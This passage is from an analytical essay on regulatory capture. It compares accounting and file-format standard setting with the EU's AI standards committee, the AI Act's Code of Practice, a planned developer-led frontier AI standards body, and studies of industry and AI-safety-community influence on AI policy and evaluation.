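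The study's main weakness is that its comparison of boards with and without bankers is largely a comparison of recent boards with older ones. The board had no members from finance until the 1990s, and by 2007 they made up just under 30 per cent of it. Finance grew over the same period, and that growth could explain both the support for fair value and the appointment of former bankers. Allen and Ramanna acknowledge that they cannot tell whether members acted on their own convictions or whether outside interests had secured the appointment of people whose convictions suited them.

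*The Ideological Homogenization of the FASB* (Chakravarthy, 2014) offers another explanation, that the board's own theory shaped who joined it. In 1985 the board completed a conceptual framework to guide its later standards. Some of the framework's definitions slightly favoured the asset-and-liability view, which centres accounting on the value of what a company owns and owes, over the revenue-and-expense view, which starts from a period's income and the costs of earning it. Chakravarthy suggests that each decision based on the asset-and-liability view made the next one easier to settle in the same way, until the board no longer treated the choice between the two views as open.

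Chakravarthy compared 762 votes by board members with the positions of their sponsoring organisations, such as the professional body for auditors. Members chosen after 1985 voted less like their sponsors and more like one another, especially on standards that favoured the asset-and-liability view. They seem to have held this view before joining the board. Ten people who had signed sponsors' letters to the board later became members, and those appointed after 1985 had already favoured such standards more strongly in their letters. That sample is small, and Chakravarthy could not observe how the trustees chose among candidates.

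By the end of the period there was very little opposition to fair value on the board. Chakravarthy (2018), in *Ideological diversity in standard setting*, found that board members who dissented on fair value standards between 1996 and 2007 explicitly argued for even more use of fair value in all but one case, and never argued for less.

This is good evidence of a shared outlook, but much weaker evidence of capture. When the board was drafting its definitions, the audit firm Deloitte, Haskins and Sells cited a study whose respondents preferred the revenue-and-expense view by more than 11 to 1. The board moved away from what many of its constituents wanted, though some financial firms welcomed the result. A committee can therefore come to share a professional theory that much of the industry dislikes.

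Different members would probably have voted much as these did, as long as the trustees kept choosing people with the same view. New data might not have changed their votes either, because studies can measure how often fair value estimates are wrong but not how much error an investor should accept in return for more current figures.

### The vote on Office Open XML

Office Open XML is the file format in which Microsoft's Word, Excel and PowerPoint save documents. By 2006 some governments wanted to store their records in formats that no single company controlled. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had already approved a rival format, OpenDocument, which IBM and Sun Microsystems supported. Microsoft took its format to Ecma, an industry association, which published it as a standard and submitted it to ISO for rapid approval.

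Each country had one vote, usually decided by a national standards committee. To pass, the proposal needed two thirds of the votes of "participating" countries, which take on extra duties in the responsible committee, and no more than a quarter of all national votes against. In September 2007 it narrowly failed, with 53 per cent of participating countries in favour and 26 per cent of all votes against. After revisions and a second round of voting, the figures in March 2008 were 75 and 14 per cent, and the format became an international standard.

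In the months before the first ballot, several countries upgraded to participating status, and most of them voted yes. In Sweden, more than twenty companies, many of them Microsoft's business partners, joined the national committee around the time of its vote, and the committee voted in favour. Microsoft then acknowledged that an employee had offered partners marketing support if they joined and voted yes, and called the offer a mistake. The Swedish standards institute annulled the result, though its stated reason was that one company had voted more than once. Sweden abstained in the ballot.

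Many countries had joined the ISO subcommittee on document formats as participating members, but some then failed to vote on its other business, and the subcommittee had trouble getting enough votes to make routine decisions valid. This also suggests that the newcomers had joined for a single vote. Microsoft's opponents had commercial interests too, and IBM campaigned hard against the format.

This is the clearest case here of influence through seats. Engineers on both sides could read the same text of some 6,000 pages, and the format did not change in the days when the Swedish majority appeared. With the earlier members and the same knowledge, Sweden might well have voted differently. But new seats cannot explain the whole outcome, because the proposal failed in September even with the new participating countries. Before the second round, national bodies had submitted thousands of comments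 and Ecma had proposed changes in response. Delegates had only five days in Geneva to deal with them and approved most of the changes without discussing each one. Some countries may still have switched because they thought the text had improved.

The votes had much more influence on whether the text became a standard than on what it said. Ecma's text described what Microsoft's programs already did, including their mistakes. In one of the format's two date systems, spreadsheets had to treat 1900 as a leap year, which it was not, because Excel had copied this error from an older program. National committees could demand corrections or reject the proposal, but they had no practical way to write a different format for Microsoft's documents.

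The Swedish vote also shows that the date of a seat count matters. A count made a month earlier would have missed most of the companies that produced the majority. The same could happen with the European committee on AI standards if companies joined shortly before an important ballot.

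## Counts of who writes AI standards

Outsiders would have trouble noticing such a change, because the committee, JTC 21, publishes no list of its members. Two attempts to count them differ on whether industry has a majority. An industry majority alone could explain a text that follows industry practice. If industry is in the minority, the third of the four tests applies, and more likely explanations are a shared outlook, better arguments or control of the drafts.

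### Two counts, two majorities

Corporate Europe Observatory published the first count in January 2025. The committee's secretariat had not answered a request for a list of participants, so the organisation's researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21. They added people named in others' posts and a few more from sources such as conference profiles. Of the 143 people they found, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, 13 from civil society, and 29 from outside these groups.

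More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies, most of which had only one person on the list. Nearly a quarter worked for American companies, including four from Microsoft, four from IBM and two from Amazon. All four members from Chinese companies worked for Huawei.

The second count comes from a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. The European Commission, which has no official statistics, cited it in its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. According to the Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. The Commission did not give the exact share or the number of respondents, and outsiders cannot access the platform that holds the results.

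The Commission had earlier acknowledged, in a written answer quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory, that industry "still represents the majority of participants". Differences in method are a likelier explanation for the discrepancy than a change in membership during the two months between the first count and the questionnaire.

One such difference is how to classify consultants. If all 29 people outside Corporate Europe Observatory's main groups had no industry ties, its list has 78 people from industry and consultancies and 65 others. The questionnaire had a category for independents, which a self-employed consultant might well choose. If seven of the 24 consultants did so, people from outside industry would have a majority of 72 to 71. If all of them did, 62 per cent of the 143 people would be counted as outside industry. Employees of Deloitte or Ernst & Young, which each had several people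 on the list, would probably not call themselves independent, but seven other consultants would be enough to change the majority.

Small companies are also hard to classify. Small Business Standards, which represents them, is one of four organisations accredited under EU law to speak for interests that standards bodies tend to neglect. The other three represent consumers, workers and the environment. But small companies that sell AI software have much the same reason as large ones to want an easy test.

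Corporate Europe Observatory also knew its list was incomplete, since the Commission had told it that more than 200 experts were involved. If there were exactly 200, the list left out 57. Industry and consultancies would have 39 per cent of the seats if none of those 57 belonged to them, and 68 per cent if all did. So the true share could have been well below or well above half, even if the researchers had classified all 143 people correctly. Euronews (2025) nevertheless described the 143 as the members taking part in the committee.

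Consultants and companies may be more likely than civil servants to mention JTC 21 online, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that any kind of member was more likely to do so. A seat on the committee is good advertising for a consultant, and companies may like the publicity too, while civil servants have less to gain from it. An Oracle executive wrote on LinkedIn that the company was "proud to be at the forefront" of AI standardisation.

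The questionnaire could be biased in the other direction, because the people most interested in diversity may well have been the most likely to answer. If a committee had 110 members from industry and consultancies and 90 others, and 40 per cent of the first group and 70 per cent of the second answered, it would have 44 answers from the first group and 63 from the second. The second group would then appear to hold 59 per cent of the seats instead of 45 per cent. But an official from the European Trade Union Confederation chairs the task group, and a trade unionist who wants more seats for civil society has no obvious reason to exaggerate how many it already has.

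### Missing affiliations

The Commission could not have checked either count against the official list of members. A few of its officials can see the list on the standards bodies' platform, but the list shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the experts' affiliations in May 2025, the Commission answered that it had no document showing them.

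Participants are also wary of naming each other. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission defended the system's transparency by citing a code of conduct that participants hear at the start of each meeting. Under that code, participants who use information from outside the official minutes must not reveal who said it, or that person's affiliation, without consent. This is narrower than a ban on naming members, but one participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the rules were too broad to allow even a discussion of who was on the committee.

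Listing participants' employers would settle part of the dispute. One anonymous expert recalled seeing people from seven countries raise their hands and voice very similar opinions, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". A former employee of the European consumer organisation BEUC described something similar. Listing participants only by country makes such a group look like broad agreement.

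Consultants do not have to declare their clients publicly, and participants in meetings hear only a person's name and country. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources suggested that large companies pay consultants to join national committees in countries where the companies have no office. If so, some of the 24 consultants in effect give a few developers extra seats. Others may work for hospitals or small companies.

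Members' current employers are also weak evidence of a shared outlook. Corporate Europe Observatory found up to 11 former employees of IBM, Google, Microsoft and Huawei on the committee, six of them long-time IBM staff. If one of them now teaches at a university, someone counting seats by employer would record her as an academic. She may still share her former colleagues' idea of a good test, or may have left because she disagreed with it. To find out, a researcher would have to ask her or compare her proposals with theirs.

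Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to adopt rules like those for its own expert groups, so that experts' affiliations, consultants' clients and working documents would become public. The Commission refused because members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and applying that rule to JTC 21 would bar the companies that make AI systems and deprive the committee of their expertise. This is a reasonable objection to copying all the rules, but requiring experts to disclose their employers would exclude nobody. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on the standards bodies' business model. These bodies sell their standards, which gives them a reason to protect drafts, but less clearly a reason to withhold a list of names.

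### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. She opened an inquiry that September and reminded the Commission that it must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring". In its reply, the Commission listed seven officials who follow JTC 21 as observers, five of them from the unit that oversees the AI Act's implementation. About a dozen officials had also reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025 and found several problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements.

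In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman wrote that important issues remained, particularly about transparency. The Commission had argued that the *Public.Resource.Org* judgment gave the public no right to minutes or experts' contributions. She pointed out that the Court had ruled only on finished standards and had taken no position on minutes, agendas or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting before mid-June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to make the standards bodies more open.

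The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. She cited the Commission's review of finished standards, its concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and its work to increase civil society's participation. She also called for more openness and made a series of suggestions. Her office emphasised this part of the decision in its news release, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

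Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, and CEN and CENELEC are private bodies outside her remit. The decision therefore does not resolve the dispute over the two counts. She issued it six weeks after EN 18286 became a harmonised standard.

### Votes and drafts

Even a perfect count of the experts in JTC 21's working groups would not show who votes, because national delegations vote on the drafts and take the strategic decisions. The experts speak for themselves and their employers and try to reach consensus on a text. Each delegation presents a position that its national committee has agreed. The four accredited organisations may take part but have no vote. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, so it adds several people to a count of experts but no votes.

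National committees are therefore more informative about voting power, and a few national bodies publish their members. Corporate Europe Observatory found these shares:

| National committee | Industry | Civil society |
|---|---|---|
| France | More than half | 4% |
| United Kingdom | More than half | 2 of 89 members |
| Netherlands | 30 of 52 members | Fewer members than Philips has branches on the committee |

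This is the best evidence that industry has a majority where it matters, because it comes from official lists rather than LinkedIn. But it covers only three countries, and committees that publish their members may differ from those that don't. Large companies have another advantage because they can join the national committee in every country where they have a branch, while a German start-up or charity will usually be on only one.

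Members of a national committee also differ in how much they do. An officer on one such committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. A representative of a non-profit organisation said it took nine months to get access to documents, and a seat count during that time would have included the representative despite their not being able to read the drafts.

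Some companies have roles that give them more influence than an ordinary seat would. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. In February 2024 the Irish standards body and Microsoft hosted a meeting of all the delegations at Microsoft's Dublin office, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. A head of delegation must present the agreed national position, but one expert said "the real influence is in how you say things", such as abstaining in a way that prompts others to object. This resembles Kwak's account of influence through relationships and standing, although a skilled negotiator without prestige could do the same.

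Industry's critics also have leading roles. A union official and a representative of ANEC co-chair the inclusiveness group. Small Business Standards leads the working group that drafts some of the most important standards for the AI Act, those on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

Much of the material in JTC 21's standards comes from committees that neither count covered. In an overview that the committee's chair published in late 2024, more than a third of the standards in progress closely resembled international ones from ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. Seven of the international standards had a named editor, and six of those editors represented companies. Microsoft employees edited two, and an IBM employee edited one. Civil society groups accredited in Europe have no automatic right to join the international work, and joining would roughly double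 the staff and money they need. A developer could therefore influence a European standard by editing the international version, whatever its share of seats in JTC 21.

But writing the first text does not guarantee its adoption. One of Microsoft's two texts was ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that the Commission rejected for the AI Act. An expert active in both committees said that large technology companies had pushed hard for JTC 21 to use it. After a dispute that delayed the work by more than a year, the committee agreed to review it line by line and depart from it where necessary. If industry did have a majority, it was not enough to get the text adopted unchanged.

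The Commission defends industry's large role by saying that turning legal requirements into specifications takes "highly technical profiles and industry expertise". Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties sees that belief as the industry's main success. "Industry have convinced legislators it is a technical problem," he told Corporate Europe Observatory. Both are partly right, since engineers have special authority on questions of fact but not on questions of value. If legislators treat both kinds of question as technical, they will look for technically trained members, and a committee formally independent of industry could still think much as industry's engineers do.

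In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to the whole European standards system. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the changes would speed up the system and give smaller companies more representation. That would make it harder for a few multinationals to dominate, but industry's share of the seats could remain as large as before.

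### Access to the Code of Practice

The AI Act uses a different method for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties. Its chairs and vice-chairs, who were responsible for the drafts, included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake and various academics. The Commission's AI Office invited model providers and national authorities to take part, and gave everyone else a supporting role.

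Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in the process, and the Commission received 430 written submissions. Developers of general-purpose models were a small minority of the participants. But Corporate Europe Observatory objected that the developers also had workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs that other participants could not attend.

A list of participants does not show how much of the chairs' time each one got, and the differences can be large. Suppose the chairs spend two hours with ten developers and another two hours with 990 other participants. That works out to 12 minutes for each developer and about seven seconds for each of the others.

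In January 2025, before the drafting was finished, Corporate Europe Observatory predicted that the developers would do "the bulk of the work". Bengio and his fellow chair Nuria Oliver presented the first draft, released in November 2024, as a constraint on developers, who would have to follow basic rules and reduce risks that they were "uniquely placed to address". Meeting developers separately also makes practical sense, because they may not want to discuss some of what they know about their models in front of competitors or the public. But that doesn't explain why civil society groups could not have had equally long meetings of their own.

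The workshops show that developers had better access, but not what they achieved with it. Lobbyists with excellent access often fail, as Young found for the Basel Committee. A stronger test would compare successive drafts with what each group had asked for. Passages that changed after the workshops in ways only developers had requested would be evidence of influence. The chairs' reasons for accepting those requests would help to show whether they were persuaded by good arguments or deferred to the developers.

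### An authority founded by developers

In the United States, three leading developers are planning their own standards body. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made the original proposal in July 2026, as reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). He wanted an American-led body that would examine the most advanced models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves.

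OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea of an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, summarised a report by the news site The Information. The founders had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and had considered several well-known figures for chief executive. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, so as of December 2026 it has no track record.

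Unlike FINRA, the version of the plan that Stan describes has no government oversight, and its enforcement powers were still undefined in September. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA and approves its rules, and most brokers who deal with the public have to belong to FINRA. The three developers had wanted federal oversight at first, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

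Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, and wrote that the dispute was about "who writes them, who gets to participate". Stigler would have expected this complaint, since he thought industries mainly want regulation that keeps out new competitors. Tallies that treat industry as a single interest miss this kind of disagreement. If Cohere and the three founders each had a seat, a tally would show four seats for industry, although Cohere might vote with the critics on any rule that only the largest companies could afford to follow.

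Hassabis wrote that the money would probably have to come mostly from industry, to attract "world-class technical talent" and pay for the computing power that large-scale tests require. Industry funding would give the staff a financial reason to keep developers content even if no developer sat on the board. Filling the posts with people from government or independent research groups that evaluate models would reduce the number of industry seats but not the dependence on industry money.

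It might not change the staff's outlook either. Few people know how to test the most advanced models, and many of them have worked at a developer or learned from people who did. By certifying auditors, the authority would also decide what counts as competence in testing. So an auditor with no job, shares or contract with a developer could still have qualified by learning to test models the way developers do.

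## Interviews and document studies of influence on AI policy

Some influence doesn't appear in a committee's membership list, such as that of private dinners, research grants and the training that taught auditors what a good test looks like. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) studied such influence in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* through the first broad set of interviews with people who work on AI policy. Other researchers have examined news reports, hearings and letters to American agencies.

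### Seventeen interviews

Kevin Wei held 17 online interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. One was with a group, so slightly more than 17 people took part. Two interviews were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and other researchers, six with American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with European think tanks. Wei and colleagues found these experts through professional lists, web searches and referrals, and tried to include a range of political views. They approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models, so the interviews reflect outsiders' views of the industry.

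Wei asked what regulation should achieve and what companies wanted from it, then showed the interviewees a table of channels of influence and asked which mattered most. Two co-authors coded the transcripts independently, and Wei and another co-author settled any disagreements. Six channels came up most often:

| Channel | What it means | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies frame the problem or set the priorities | 15 |
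| Advocacy | Companies lobby, hold meetings and speak at hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies influence academics, who influence policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold or select information, or mislead | 9 |
| Status | Policymakers adopt the views of people they look up to | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence journalists or what they publish | 7 |

Donations and gifts came up in four interviews. The revolving door, group identity and relationship networks each came up in between three and six.

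These counts measure how many experts consider a channel important, not how much it changes policy. One interviewee mentioned a trade association's $25 million advertising campaign, which anyone in Washington could have seen, but perhaps only a few people would know if a friend's phone call persuaded a senator to drop a clause. The sample is also small. Even if Wei had chosen the 17 experts at random, a count of 7 would be compatible with a true share of about 18 to 67 per cent.

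At face value, the counts do not support the claim that a shared outlook matters most. No interviewee suggested that regulators identify with the AI industry in the way Kwak described for finance. Where group identity mattered, it was mostly loyalty to a political party or, in Europe, to local companies. Kwak's idea of status had more support. One interviewee said elected officials want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Another described executives who dismiss outside experts as out of date and claim that the engineers who build AI know there is nothing to fear.

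However, the result depends on how one classifies the channels. Wei and colleagues class agenda-setting as information capture, but their definition of agenda-setting includes cases where regulators adopt the industry's goals, norms and models of risk. Suppose an official attends a company's workshop on the dangers of AI and adopts its list of dangers and its way of measuring them. This would be cultural capture if she accepted the list because she admired the speakers, but information capture if she had no other list. An interviewee who saw her at the workshop would probably call it agenda-setting in both cases.

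Some interviewees gave examples that directly concern evaluation. One said that companies' voluntary policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating the military about its own statistics. An official may lose these arguments without coming to share the company's view.

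The former staffer also said that companies can support academics who already agree with them instead of paying people to change their minds. This complicates the fourth test, whether a view persists where no money is at stake. Each of these academics would hold the same view without the money, but fewer people would hear it. A researcher who interviewed them would find them all sincere, although company funding had determined which of them had a professorship or a seat on an advisory board.

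Most interviewees did not believe that American AI policy was already captured. They mainly worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Wei carried out the interviews before there were any general-purpose AI rules to enforce, so the interviews provide little evidence about how officials behave when they have to decide whether a particular model passes.

### News reports and hearings

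In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles. According to a summary by the AI Accountability Lab, their research group, the articles covered the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The researchers found 249 instances. The most common kinds were attempts to shape the debate and to get around existing laws. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation.

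Birhane and colleagues call the growing influence of AI companies an emergency, but state that their study does not measure how much capture occurs. An executive who tells a reporter that regulation stifles innovation may add to the study's total even if no official believes him. Birhane and colleagues also cite evidence that journalists quote companies far more often than civil society groups. News articles therefore probably include much of what companies say in public and little of what they do in private.

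Officials' own words are more informative. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses the hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and the paper traces how they influenced the prevailing view of what AI does and what government should do about it. Transcripts can show that senators and executives talk about AI in the same way, but who learned this from whom is harder to tell.

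### Who brings evidence to regulators

Wendy Wagner's theory of information capture concerns the written comments that American agencies must consider when planning a new rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) checked whether companies supply most of the evidence in the comments about AI.

Tran and colleagues chose 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten agencies, all closely related to AI and all followed by some government response. These had attracted 13,698 comments. The researchers excluded comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, as well as mass mailings and files they could not read, which left 2,664 comments. They used a language model to extract the citations and checked it against comments they had annotated by hand.

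Longer comments contain more citations, so the comparison has to allow for length. Tran and colleagues estimated

log C = a + b + 1.26L + u + v

where C is the expected number of citations, a is the baseline for a business, b is the difference for another type of commenter, and L is the logarithm of the comment's length relative to the average. The terms u and v allow for differences between organisations and between the proposals they were commenting on. The results were:

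| Commenter | Citations in a comment of typical length | Research articles cited, relative to businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| University | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| Civil society | 9.3 | 3.4 |
| Government body | 8.6 | 5.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 | 1.1 |
| Individual | 2.5 | 0.6 |

For universities, b is 0.876, which means their comments have 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Doubling the length of a comment also multiplies its citations by about 2.4, so a business would typically have to write twice as much as a university to cite as many sources.

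After correcting for multiple comparisons, Tran and colleagues found that businesses were no more likely than other commenters to cite their own work. Of the 779 commenters, 38 made more than half of all self-citations, including 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and 9 universities. When businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38 per cent for universities. The figure for businesses is based on only 117 citations.

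Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. This is good evidence against the version of the theory in which companies dominate the record by citing more studies than anyone else. It is weaker evidence against Wagner's version, which concerns the sheer volume of material, because comparing comments at equal length removes some of the difference in volume. Companies may also supply their own data without citing anything, or link to a technical report on their website, which the study would usually count as a website.

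The study also doesn't show which comments changed a rule. Tran and colleagues review earlier research on other subjects, which found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. If that is also true for AI, the number of sources cited cannot be the reason. Officials might be responding to companies' unpublished data, to lobbying elsewhere or to a famous name on the letter, and only the last would fit Kwak's theory of status.

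In the study's terms, an "issue advocate" uses evidence to narrow officials' choices, and an "honest broker" uses it to widen them. Tran and colleagues place civil society groups among the honest brokers because these groups cite many kinds of sources. But a group can cite court rulings, statistics and research that all favour the same policy, and the data don't record what each comment recommended. University affiliation doesn't guarantee independence either, since industry influence on academics came up in ten of Wei's interviews.

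### The shared culture of AI safety research

Many of the people who design tests for advanced models belong to a research community that Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, trace to effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism gives great moral weight to the distant future. Ahmed and colleagues argue that people interested in these ideas and in the risk of human extinction have merged into one epistemic community, roughly in Haas's sense of the term.

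Ahmed and colleagues studied web forums, career advice, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, which they say reinforce each other. A student might join a reading group, take career advice from the same community, get a job at a developer and then follow its research on the forums. Money also helped the community grow. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried funded many of its projects through his Future Fund, which closed when his company went bankrupt. They found that the community kept thriving afterward.

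*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code of conduct for the field and draws on findings about its close networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation. It treats these as risks for a small group with a large influence on policy, because members may stop noticing assumptions they all share. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that the field escaped some of academia's faults by building its own institutions outside universities, but may also have lost some of academia's strengths.

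Ahmed and colleagues give good reasons to think that the AI safety community has a common outlook, but they deliberately did not study other communities in depth. Cardiologists and tax lawyers also have jargon and close networks, so it is unclear whether AI safety researchers are unusually uniform. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes how the field has changed in response to criticism, adding work on governance and on the safety of whole systems, including the people and organisations around a model.

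A shared culture may also come from outside the industry. Ahmed and colleagues found members of the community throughout technology companies, universities and policy organisations. A developer's engineer and a government evaluator who agree about how to test a model may both have learned the approach on the same forum before they started their careers.

### Funding, shares and staff moves

Developers now pay for part of the research on how to test their models. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have financially supported the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI contribute to the AI Safety Fund, which gives grants to independent researchers, and Meta has funded university work on new benchmarks. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification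 Organizations* (2026) explains that independent evaluators usually examine a model only when its developer invites or pays them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts on the most advanced models hold shares in the companies that build them. An auditor with such shares could lose money by failing a model. The paper recommends public registers of interests and a waiting period for staff who move between auditors and the companies they audit.

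Evaluators' commercial interests can also favour stricter rules for AI developers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from the think tank RAND, recommends more security testing and auditing of AI companies. The recommendations may be right, but the agenda's conflict-of-interest statement discloses that several of them could expand the market for Irregular, a company that sells such services.

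Evidence on staff moves consists mostly of individual cases. Wei's interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who joined the developer Mistral and lobbied for an exemption from parts of the AI Act. They also mentioned a top aide to the US Senate's majority leader who moved to Microsoft. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes moves between developers. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they disagreed with its approach to safety, and other safety researchers later moved from OpenAI to Anthropic too.

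None of these works counts how often people move between developers, evaluators and government institutes, as Lucca and colleagues did for bank regulators. A count alone would not show whether evaluators who favor developers do so out of loyalty to a past employer or hope of a future job. That would also take data on when they made their decisions, like Jeffrey Cohen's data on broadcasting commissioners.

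### Whose outlook does the safety field carry?

People who agree that the field has a common outlook disagree about whom it serves. Some critics think developers' priorities shape that outlook, others think the field's rules protect the largest companies from competitors, and a third group thinks the safety community is itself the outside influence on governments.

Yew and Judge argue that developers benefit from safety evaluations because evaluations can help them change future rules. The legal scholar Tim Wu describes this as one of two ways companies can reduce the burden of law, the other being to avoid existing rules. Developers describe evaluations as rigorous enough to trigger safeguards under their voluntary policies, but they also describe the science of evaluation as too young for detailed law. Writing about a California bill in 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called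 this "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge argue that more research then makes the voluntary policies look more scientific while binding rules are still delayed.

Yew and Judge do not claim that the tests are useless or that the researchers are insincere. Their evidence consists largely of companies' public statements. The science of evaluation is young, so a researcher with no ties to industry might give the same advice as Amodei. To establish their reading, Yew and Judge would have to show that developers' money changed what the field studies or recommends. They could do this, for example, by showing that researchers who received a developer's grant turned from binding rules to voluntary tests, while similar researchers who narrowly missed getting one did not. It would also help to know whether developers drop their objection to detailed rules as the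 tests improve.

Critics who think that safety rules protect large companies start from Stigler's theory. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that laws aimed at a particular technology tend to entrench established companies, which are well organised and will shape the rules meant to restrain them. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* adds that lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the companies they want to regulate. Aidan Gomez of Cohere made a similar complaint when he called the planned standards authority a cartel.

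The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, compares safety advocates to the Baptists in an old story about alcohol laws. Baptists supported a ban on Sunday sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers quietly supported it because it was good for business. On this view, safety researchers can be sincere and still help large developers.

The economic argument is that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. If a set of required tests costs $5 million a year, that is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and half of revenue for one that earns $10 million. But a fixed cost alone doesn't prove capture, since a small company's model can be just as dangerous as a large company's. These critics would have to show that large developers sought the rule, that it burdened smaller rivals more than safety required, and that a cheaper rule would have protected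 the public as well.

Wei's interviews give this reading limited support. Only three interviewees discussed using regulation to hold back competitors. One thought such barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars. The former congressional staffer thought large companies might want the law to require what they already do, which would cost them little and force competitors to do the same. Large developers have also opposed some binding rules, which is hard to explain if they mainly see regulation as protection.

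On the third reading, the safety community restrains developers and has persuaded governments to share its concerns. Its supporters can point to the researchers who left OpenAI over safety. Critics consider this influence undue. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) describes how an extinction warning from the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, reappeared in a speech to the European Parliament. A year later Yoshua Bengio, a prominent voice on such risks, became chair of a working group on the Code of Practice.

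*DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a press report on effective altruists in Washington, quotes an AI and biosecurity researcher who thinks policymakers take these risks for granted because they have heard about them so often. The researcher asked for anonymity to avoid losing funding, so money may discourage dissent here as well. The report also names RAND, where Wei was a fellow, as a place where effective altruism has influence. Supporters of this reading could therefore argue that Wei's questions, which concerned only corporate influence, left out an influence present at Wei's own institution. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that other special interests can also sway policy.

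Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, a movement that persuades officials has captured them only if it acts for the industry. Critics would also have to show that officials would have had different priorities without the movement, which is difficult because many voters worry about AI too. In a poll that the R Street Institute cites, 57 per cent of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high. Supporters who say that the community restrains developers would have to name rules or practices that developers resisted and then had to accept. Researchers who leave one developer for another have shown independence from their first employer, but they still depend on the industry for a salary.

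The three readings overlap, since a sincere movement can restrain developers in some ways and help the largest of them in others. They would be easiest to separate in a dispute over a bill that most large developers oppose. If safety researchers funded by developers also opposed it, while similar researchers without such funding supported it, that would favour Yew and Judge's reading. If both groups supported it and it passed largely unchanged, that would show the community can influence governments against the developers' wishes. If large developers dropped their opposition only after amendments that mainly burdened their smaller rivals, Stigler's followers would have the better explanation.

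## Measurements of AI safety benchmarks and evaluation methods

Examining the tests themselves is another way to find out whose priorities the safety field follows. A developer's priorities can shape how a test is scored, the terms on which outsiders may run it, and which harms it covers. The makers of the hypothetical emergency-call software made such choices.

Researchers have found all these kinds of faults in real AI tests. But a fault alone doesn't show capture. It may also arise because good measurement cost too much, because some harms are easier to count than others, or because the science is new.

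### Safety scores that rise with ability

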